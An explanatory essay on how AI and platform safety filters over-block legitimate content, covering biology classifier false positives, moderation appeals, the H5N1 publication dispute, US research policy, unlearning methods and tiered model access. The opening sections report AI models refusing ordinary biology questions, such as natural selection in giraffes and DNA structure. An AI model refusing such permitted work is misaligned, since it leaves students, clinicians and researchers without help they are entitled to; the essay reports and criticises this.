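When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. An anonymous test from that time, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (seconds0.pages.dev), shows the effect on ordinary questions. The tester submitted the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight MMLU exam subjects through Anthropic's coding tool.

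| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

In total, the filter blocked 43 of 120 questions, or 36%. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all of them. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Fable 5 blocked four more school biology questions than virology questions, which the tester emphasises, but a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The results more reliably show that the filter didn't separate school biology from virology, the subject it was more likely meant to restrict. Blocked questions produced error messages instead of answers from a weaker model, so the effect of a mistake depended partly on which Anthropic product someone used.

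These figures are now out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the less capable model. If people asked similar questions before and after the update, Anthropic later decided to allow roughly six out of seven requests that the original classifier had blocked. The update was meant to help students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Virologists gained much less, because their subject remained restricted.

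A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks, so the 85% reduction isn't one. Even when that rate is low, most blocks can be wrong. Suppose people ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would make 99 correct blocks and 9,999 wrong ones. About 99% of the people it blocked would have a legitimate complaint, even though the filter was right about 99% of questions. Harmful requests are presumably rare, so even a good filter will probably draw many complaints. Blocking all 15 questions in a school subject is a much more basic failure, which the rarity of harmful requests doesn't explain.

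Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. This result is for Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as the public Fable 5.1 but more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It is therefore weak evidence of how often the public version's biology filter blocks harmless questions. Fable 5.1 kept the biology safeguards of Fable 5. For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, still described the biology safeguards as strong.

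Biologists have also complained about other Claude models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in patient samples to make the genetic material of microbes easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four leading models that anyone can download did answer. The researcher's colleague, an expert in the method, wrote the question and graded the answers. Two of the downloadable models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored highest at 85% each, and Opus 5 scored 75%.

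This example shows that a refusal may withhold nothing from a user who is willing to try another model. That weakens the case for blocking routine laboratory questions, but not for blocking a task that only the most capable models can do. A single question can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses biologists.

The same researcher reports that the filters were erratic. In a single week, Opus refused to explain DNA structure or the term "*k*-mer" (a short stretch of genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Scientists could at least plan around rules that were too strict if those rules were predictable.

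### Errors with martial arts and combat sports

There is much less evidence on fighting. TikTok reports that, in 2024, over 96% of the content its automated systems removed came down before anyone had viewed it. This shows that the systems are fast, but not how many of the removed videos were harmless sparring sessions. TikTok's filing also omits figures for separate categories of content, because a court found the part of California's disclosure law that required them unconstitutional. Those figures might not have helped much, since a category such as "violence" would group martial arts with everything else.

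Measuring a useful error rate would require taking a random sample of martial arts, combat sport and stage combat videos and checking how the platform had treated each one. Counting only removals would miss videos that the platform left online but stopped recommending. A martial arts teacher who depends on new viewers could lose most of her audience even if the platform removed none of her videos.

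Wrestling pages on Facebook may have had this problem. According to an undated report in Ringside News, a wrestling website, a Facebook representative told the site's founder that the company had classified combat sports as "violent content" and would limit the pages' visibility and advertising income. Facebook's automated system had also flagged numerous wrestling posts, according to the report, and the pages had no way to dispute the decisions. The report gives no error rate and relies on a conversation with one employee. The two Meta policies discussed here do not restrict combat sports in general, although Meta does bar sensitive material from advertising. Professional wrestling is also staged, so it resembles a film fight as much as a boxing match.

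## Who settles disputed cases?

The people who ran the wrestling pages that Facebook limited reportedly had no way to dispute the decision. A user can appeal the removal of a single post, first to Meta and then to an outside board, and a panel of experts may review a scientist's disputed paper. Disputes over a forget set are less visible because the people who label the examples usually settle them before anyone else sees the data.

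### Two students and a label for doubt

ConceptGuard, the benchmark that pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept, has a more explicit procedure than most. Kale and Harris took prompts and harmful answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-5 name the general concept behind each prompt, such as encryption. Two master's students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, then independently checked about 1,000 of the 6,732 results. They could accept a concept as having both beneficial and harmful uses, reject it as inherently harmful or too narrow, or mark it unclear.

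Two people labeling examples will sometimes agree by chance. Kale and Harris therefore measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The table shows how kappa works with 100 invented examples and two labels.

| | Second student accepts | Second student rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student accepts | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| First student rejects | 4 | 26 | 30 |
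| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The students agree on 92 examples, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.92. If each had accepted 70 examples at random, both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.58, and

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.34 / 0.42 ≈ 0.81.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each student had accepted 95 of the 100 examples, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and the same 92 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.16.

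The real students also reached good agreement (0.81), so they applied the guideline consistently, but two people with similar training can make the same mistake. A fraud investigator or a chemist might have drawn the line elsewhere.

The students discussed their disagreements and discarded any example that remained unclear. They then merged narrow concepts into broader ones, and kept a merged group only if both students had assigned more than 90% of the same examples to it. This left 2,583 of the original 6,732 examples. The paper doesn't report how many of the others were disputed and how many belonged to very small groups.

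Discarding unclear examples makes sense for a benchmark, since a score means little if the correct answers are in doubt. But it removes the hardest cases. The benchmark also excludes inherently malicious concepts, which are the most serious cases and often the easiest to judge. A developer has to handle both kinds, because a released model will respond in some way to every request it gets.

The students also disagreed with the AI model that graded the answers, with an average kappa of only 0.44 on 200 answers they graded themselves. After talking to the students, Kale and Harris concluded that examples in the model's instructions had skewed its grades. Instead of shrinking the dataset, they replaced the examples with explicit criteria, and kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample.

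### Appeals over violent images

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts on its platforms. The Board chooses cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. The Board reviews standard cases in depth and issues summary decisions when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board brings a case to its attention.

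In 2023, the Board considered a video of people injured and killed in a strike at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's rules barred visible internal organs, and the Board agreed with the company that it was hard to tell whether the video showed any. The Board decided that content "on the borderline" should stay up behind a warning screen, visible only to adults, because the public had an exceptionally strong interest in information about the conflict. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, reproduces the Board's reasoning.

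The Board also objected that Meta had stopped recommending the restored video to users. Meta accepted the ruling but planned no concrete policy changes to its automated moderation, according to The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel Hamas Videos*. Although the appeal helped one user, it did not make the same mistake less likely for others.

A later case shows how much the outcome can depend on who reviews a post. In May 2024, someone shot and killed a candidate for mayor at a campaign rally in Mexico. Four news media accounts shared similar videos of the killing. The Oversight Board's *Candidate for Mayor Assassinated in Mexico* (2024) concluded that Meta had treated the posts differently, although three should have stayed up under Meta's newsworthiness allowance, an exception for content in the public interest. The Board invited public comments for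 two weeks before it decided.

In *New Decision Reveals Meta’s Uneven Treatment of News Reporting*, the Oversight Board also questioned whether the allowance was effective. The Board wanted a written exception to the rule against third-party footage showing the moment of an attack on visible victims. That seems sensible, because the first reviewer can apply a written exception, whereas a discretionary allowance helps only if someone notices that a post deserves it.

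The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (April 2026) dealt with four more removals. A dermatology teacher had posted a video of someone peeling skin from their hand, with advice on infection. A news organisation had published a video of a Ukrainian soldier's slit throat as evidence of torture. The other two posts showed people burned in a gas explosion in Mexico City. Meta restored all four after the Board raised them, and put the video of the soldier behind a warning screen for adults.

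The users mostly defended their posts by explaining their purpose, but Meta restored them because of what the images showed. The skin video contained no visible muscle or bone, one burn video darkened as it focused on the victims, and the slit throat appeared only in still images. Meta's reason for restoring the teacher's video would also have protected it if someone had posted it to disgust people, and a teacher whose video showed slightly deeper tissue might have lost.

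This happened partly because the policy's introduction permits content that raises awareness, while its detailed rules contain no such exception. The Board had recommended such an exception for footage of human rights abuses. Meta kept its practice of removing such videos by default and considering their context only if the case reaches more senior staff.

The four posts dated from August and September 2025, and the correction was published about seven months later. It sets no precedent because it was a summary decision. Under the Board's charter, which CYRILLA quotes, the Board's other decisions are "highly persuasive" in later cases with similar facts and policies.

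### Two bird flu studies

Experts can also disagree after reading the same evidence and discussing it at length. In autumn 2011, two research teams submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The results were a warning that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but someone might also use them to start one.

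The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the papers without certain details. The advice wasn't binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

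Other experts soon reached a different conclusion. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) recounts that the two teams and other influenza researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments in January 2012. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered public health and influenza experts, who recommended publishing both papers in full once certain security and communication issues were addressed. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, attended the meeting and was "disappointed" by the result, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The choice of experts may explain part of the difference, since people who track influenza outbreaks would see the benefits of the research more readily than people who study bioterrorism.

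The NSABB met again in late March. By then the authors had revised and clarified their papers, and the members heard unpublished data on the virus's spread and a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

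The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information and cooperate less. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse. They also doubted that the benefits would come quickly, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to use the findings. The two sides disagreed about facts and predictions as well as how much risk to accept.

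The lack of a system for restricted sharing may also have influenced the outcome. *Nature* and *Science* had agreed in principle to cut the details if the government developed a way to give them to people with a legitimate need. In March, the NSABB still described a "critical need" for such a system. Without one, redacting a paper would have kept the details from health officials as well as attackers.

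The government accepted the new advice in April. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, said the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness. He added that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work under Dutch law. Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, according to the National Academies' timeline.

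The papers, the evidence and the participants all changed between the two votes, so nobody can tell from the record which change mattered most. Outsiders also couldn't check the classified briefing. But the NSABB published both the majority's and the dissenters' reasons, along with the test it had applied. The test favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant near-term danger, or the risks were too great for any benefit to justify. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict knowledge. The keyword rules for violent movement reverse that burden, since nobody has to argue that a clip is dangerous.

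One of the two possible mistakes was also harder to undo. The NSABB could reverse its advice to withhold details, and publication would only have been delayed by some months, but nobody could have withdrawn the details once they were published. Developers who release models for download face the same problem. They can restore a lost ability in the next version, but they can't remove a dangerous one from the copies people already have.

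### The US rules in late 2026

The NSABB thought the H5N1 dispute had come far too late, after the experiments were finished and the papers written. It wanted institutions to identify such problems early in a project. Under the current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), review begins before a project receives federal money. It dates from 20 July 2026 and replaces a 2024 policy.

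It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, for example by helping it to spread, and that could have serious consequences for society. If a project only has the potential to do this, an agency may fund it after a review:

1. The lead scientist judges whether the proposal falls under the policy and confirms the judgement in writing.
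2. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous.
3. A single independent review body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

The review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive information. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is harmless, to catch any that are wrong. The policy describes no way for scientists to appeal a rejection.

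The policy required agencies to set up the review body by 18 October. One passage sets a deadline of 17 November for them to issue guidance, while another sets it in mid-January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until both the review body and the guidance are in place. They include 40 that the government suspended in 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which critics point out spreads slowly and is treatable, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

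The drafters describe the policy as a shift from lists to an assessment of risk. It covers experiments based on what they could produce, whatever organism they involve, so it is less likely than a list to miss a danger that nobody anticipated. However, scientists find it harder to know in advance which experiments it covers. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health-emergency agency, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that it could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, considers it an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease.

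Her description of the motive is speculative, but the penalties encourage caution. A scientist who fails to recognise and report that a project has become dangerous can lose federal funding for up to five years. Many would presumably avoid a borderline project rather than take that risk, and the research they gave up would go unrecorded. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to impede work against infectious disease.

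The policy generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including developing biological models and software. A team could therefore train a protein model on viral sequences, but the ban would apply if someone proposed to make a dangerous agent that the model had designed. A group of federal agencies is to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

### Who hears the people affected?

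The table compares the procedures.

| Procedure | Who decides | Published reasons | Whom the deciders hear | Correcting an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard labels | Two students, with the researchers | The guidelines and agreement scores, but no reasons for single cases | Each other | Anyone can relabel the public dataset |
| Oversight Board | Meta first, then the Board | Yes, for the cases it takes | The user who appeals, and the public in standard cases | Meta restores the post, often months later |
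| H5N1 review | The government and journals, on the NSABB's advice | Yes, including the dissent, but some evidence was secret | The authors, health officials, editors and security experts | Possible after withholding, impossible after publication |
| US policy of 2026 | The funding agency, on the review body's advice | A yearly public report | The scientist and institution, in writing | No appeal in the policy |

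Most unlearning projects offer less than any of these. Li and colleagues came closest by having experts write and check questions, but they had no stage for gene therapy researchers or patients to object to a topic. For movement, De Matteis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree about whether throwing is violent, and no one has the job of settling it.

Requiring an appeals board for every research dataset would be excessive, because a forget set harms nobody until someone uses it. But other people reuse the labels, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP's. An appeal would be most useful when a developer adopts a dataset's labels for a model it plans to release. Even then, a taekwondo teacher with a justified complaint would have to wait for a new version of the model, while a platform could restore her video the same day.

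Some of the researchers have themselves criticised this freedom to define harm. De Matteis and colleagues admit that their idea of violence rests on cultural assumptions. Kale and Harris warn that people could use unlearning to selectively suppress facts or beneficial information. They propose evaluations that outsiders can audit concept by concept, which would reveal when a model has lost too much. Such an audit could show that a model no longer helps with benign questions about encryption. It would be less useful against a developer who had classified those questions as harmful from the start, because someone would also have to define "benign" for the audit.

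Meta has kept this power even with outside review. The Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post, but it can only recommend a change to the rule Meta used to remove it.

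## Can approved users keep what the public version loses?

The boundary between harmful and legitimate uses need not be the same for everyone, and several researchers who remove abilities from models think approved users should keep access to those abilities. For example, a taekwondo teacher who can't persuade a developer to change a forget set might still persuade the developer to give her the version of the model that hasn't unlearned the kick she teaches.

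De Matteis and colleagues suggested a "safe" motion model for the public and a full one for professionals. Both would be easy to produce, because unlearning starts from a finished model and the developer can keep the original. With Latent Code Replacement, the two versions would differ only in the overwritten codes.

Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for hazardous science, called structured access, in which a company controls who can use which version of a model. Approved virologists and security staff would get the original model, and everyone else would get the unlearned one.

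Data filtering leaves no original model to give approved users, because the model never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted database for trusted users. They found that their filtered models could use information on hazardous topics when it appeared in the prompt, so a model could read the relevant papers when a virologist asked a question. The developer could also grant access paper by paper and keep a record, which is much harder with knowledge stored in parameters. But a public model can also use such papers if someone else supplies them, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

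A few retrieved papers are probably also a poor substitute for training on a whole subject. Developers could instead train one model with the material and another without it, but each further version would need its own training run. Several researchers have tried to get both versions from a single run.

### Storing a subject where it can be deleted

During training, a model calculates how each parameter should change to reduce its error on the current text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these changes, depending on the text's topic. The whole network still processes a passage on viruses, but in selected layers the model can store what it learns from the passage only in a chosen group of units. After training, the developer deletes those units.

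Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked twenty words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "tumor", and directed what the model learned from them to 80 units in each of its first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's error by 1.69 on papers from WMDP's biology forget set and by 1.94 on educational web pages, so it harmed performance more on general text than on the text it targeted.

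A short round of training on ordinary pages repaired most of this damage. After Cloud and colleagues then briefly tried to reteach the biology, the model's error was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers, compared with 0.03 on the web pages. The difference was nearly as large when they excluded the twenty routed words, so the model had lost more than those words. But nearly all of the words are also used in ordinary medicine, and the average error on educational web pages doesn't measure how much medical knowledge the model lost.

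Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests why deleting one subject might weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring ones. They restricted what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its internal activity. Oregon, Colorado and Texas also became closely associated with that position, although the model had trained on those words in the usual way. They call this effect absorption. It helps when labels are incomplete, because unlabelled virology can still collect in the part of the model that the developer will delete. It could also draw in legitimate knowledge, so that deleting what the model knows about California also deletes some of what it knows about Oregon.

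### The cost to medicine and chemistry

Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved part of the model for biology. They used selective gradient masking, a gentler version of the 2024 method. The 2024 method blocks the training signal as it passes back through the network, which also disturbs changes elsewhere. Selective gradient masking calculates all the changes as usual, then cancels those outside the reserved part.

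The researchers tested how well the method handles missing labels by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, so a data filter would have left all of it in the training data. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it.

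For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues converted each loss into a compute penalty. If ordinary training on all the articles could reach the same loss with 62% of the compute, the penalty is 38%. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
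| Trained without all four sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved part deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Shilov and colleagues argue that their method offers the best trade-off, because at any given error on the neighbouring sciences, their model had the highest error on biology. The finished models look less favourable for a doctor, because the new method set the neighbouring sciences back 38%, compared with 7% for simply leaving out the biology articles. The new method did remove more biology, so ordinary training could match what was left with 1% of its computation, compared with 5% for the simple filter. Removing more might be worthwhile for weapons knowledge, but the damage to neighbouring sciences is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to ask about medicine.

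The full version, meaning the model before the deletion, already had an 85% penalty on biology, so an approved biologist would have received a model that knew little biology. This is probably because the biology articles could train only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser arrangement, in which they enlarged the reserved part to 256 hidden units and let the biology articles change some shared parameters. The full version's penalty on biology fell to 30%, and its penalty on the neighbouring sciences was only 3%. But some biology remained in the shared parameters, and the penalty after deletion was 88%, lower than the simple filter's 95%. A developer therefore has to choose between a more useful version for approved users and a more thorough removal for everyone else.

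### A module for each subject

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, reported a method that largely avoids the weak full version. They call it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model has a large core block and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in),

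where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the core block, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the paper, and the core learns from it about half the time, at random. The core always learns from general text. A randomly chosen module is also on for about a fifth of that text, so the core learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can choose which modules to turn on for each user. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

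Roland and colleagues' main model had 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They compared it with five models trained separately on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. The single model roughly matched all five, both on the subjects included in their training data and on those filtered out, and took a fifth of the compute needed to train them. Turning on all four modules didn't make it worse at virology, so a researcher approved for several subjects could use them together.

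When half of the training data had no labels, the modular model removed the target subjects much better than filtering did. An ordinarily trained model reached the filtered models' remaining knowledge of those subjects after 85% of its training computation, but reached the modular model's after only 60%. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering. The one exception was an unexpectedly good virology score at the largest size, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings.

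The effect on neighbouring knowledge is less clear. Core performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model, but 83% of the core data was educational web text and 15% was code, so a loss in immunology would hardly change that average. The restricted subjects were also broad. The virology module learned from virology papers in general, which would include work on vaccines, and the cybersecurity module also learned from papers on networking and operating systems. Approved users would get all of this back, so a boundary drawn too widely would affect them little, but a student without approval would lose the model's help with ordinary networking as well as with attacks.

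Roland and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement limits this method too. They also measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such models into assistants.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic already offers its most capable model in two versions, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, without removing anything from the public one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model". Organisations in biology or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

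Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains the difference in more detail for the previous pair. The public model could look for flaws in software, but the system passed requests for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission) and life sciences research to an Opus model. A vetted life scientist could use Mythos for life sciences research, but all the other safeguards stayed in place. Approval in one field therefore doesn't give access to the other, much as one of Roland and colleagues' modules can be on while the rest are off.

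The public seems to lose little in computational science generally. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. That average is a poor guide to what a virologist would lose, because the safeguards would affect a virologist's requests much more often. In protein design, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, so a request handled by an Opus model might still get a good answer. But Anthropic tested Opus without its safeguards, which ordinary users can't turn off.

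Access to Mythos has been narrow and sometimes unreliable. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, an early version, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic then extended Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence initiative, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But the company's approval was not always enough. Mythos 5 later became unavailable while US export controls applied to it, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved. Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at first.

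### Who can apply

OpenAI has comparable programmes. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a pilot for security work. Two months later, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). Approved users in the highest tier got looser rules and a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for defensive work.

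| Programme | Who can apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cybersecurity abilities in Mythos 5.2 and several other models |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers | Advanced biology abilities in Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and teams | Fewer restrictions on defensive work, in tiers |
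| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |

Individuals can join OpenAI's security programme by verifying their identity on a web page, while companies request access for a team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The biology programme is stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. It also describes controls against insider misuse, including a named person who monitors how staff use the programme. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has a separate application.

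A large university or drug company can meet these conditions more easily than others can. A retired virologist has no institution to vouch for her, and a small clinic in a poor country may not have anyone to manage insider threats. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The program is for select institutions with service agreements, so researchers elsewhere face the same friction but cannot use it.

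Free subscriptions don't restore what the public version loses. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution had to register. Biologists and chemists with these subscriptions were still limited to Opus models for their research.

The companies have a reasonable answer to part of this, which is that an institution can supervise its staff, investigate complaints and dismiss people, whereas a stranger can offer little more than a promise. OpenAI's biology terms also cover scientific education under an institution's supervision, so a student may get access through a university. It is less clear whether a school or an evening class would qualify. The security programme shows that a company can admit individuals, and a similar route might work for the less dangerous parts of biology. Verifying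 identity only establishes who someone is, but it makes misuse easier to trace.

For movement generation, nobody seems to have defined who would count as a professional. A two-person animation studio could presumably show that it qualifies, but a taekwondo teacher might not be able to. Background checks would be excessive for people who want to animate a stage punch. If the concern is that a robot might injure someone, approving the robot and the place where it will work would make more sense than approving the person typing the prompt.

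### Judging people instead of requests

OpenAI calls its security programme "identity and trust-based", meaning that it judges people more by who they are than by what they ask. This helps because a hospital's research record is harder to fake than a stated purpose.

An approved person can still misuse the model or lose a password, so the companies still check content. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. OpenAI's biology terms limit each customer to the uses in its approved application, so someone still has to decide hard cases, such as whether an unusual experiment falls within "vaccine development".

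The company decides who gets access and writes the rules for that decision. OpenAI can suspend a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Governments also influence access, as the export controls on Mythos showed. Anthropic developed its life sciences programme with the US government, and a vaccine researcher in Nairobi could have been waiting for access in September for reasons unrelated to her project. A content rule at least treats the same question the same way wherever it comes from.

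### When anyone can download the model

All these programmes depend on the company running the model itself, because it can't recall a published model or check who uses it. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the restricted modules before releasing a model for download. The company could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Maiwald and colleagues also count being able to keep two versions as an advantage over data filtering.

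Giving approved users a full version would be harder for the academic groups that build specialised biology models. These groups typically publish their models' parameters, which spares them from running a service. To offer a full version safely, they would have to host it and vet applicants, because any approved user who could download it could also pass it on. A group that couldn't afford this would probably release only the reduced version, leaving even the virologists it trusted without access to the full one.

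A developer cannot reserve the full model for approved users if it is already public. The developer can still release a "safe" motion model beside it, which may be useful to a robot maker who wants one, but anyone who prefers the original can keep using it.
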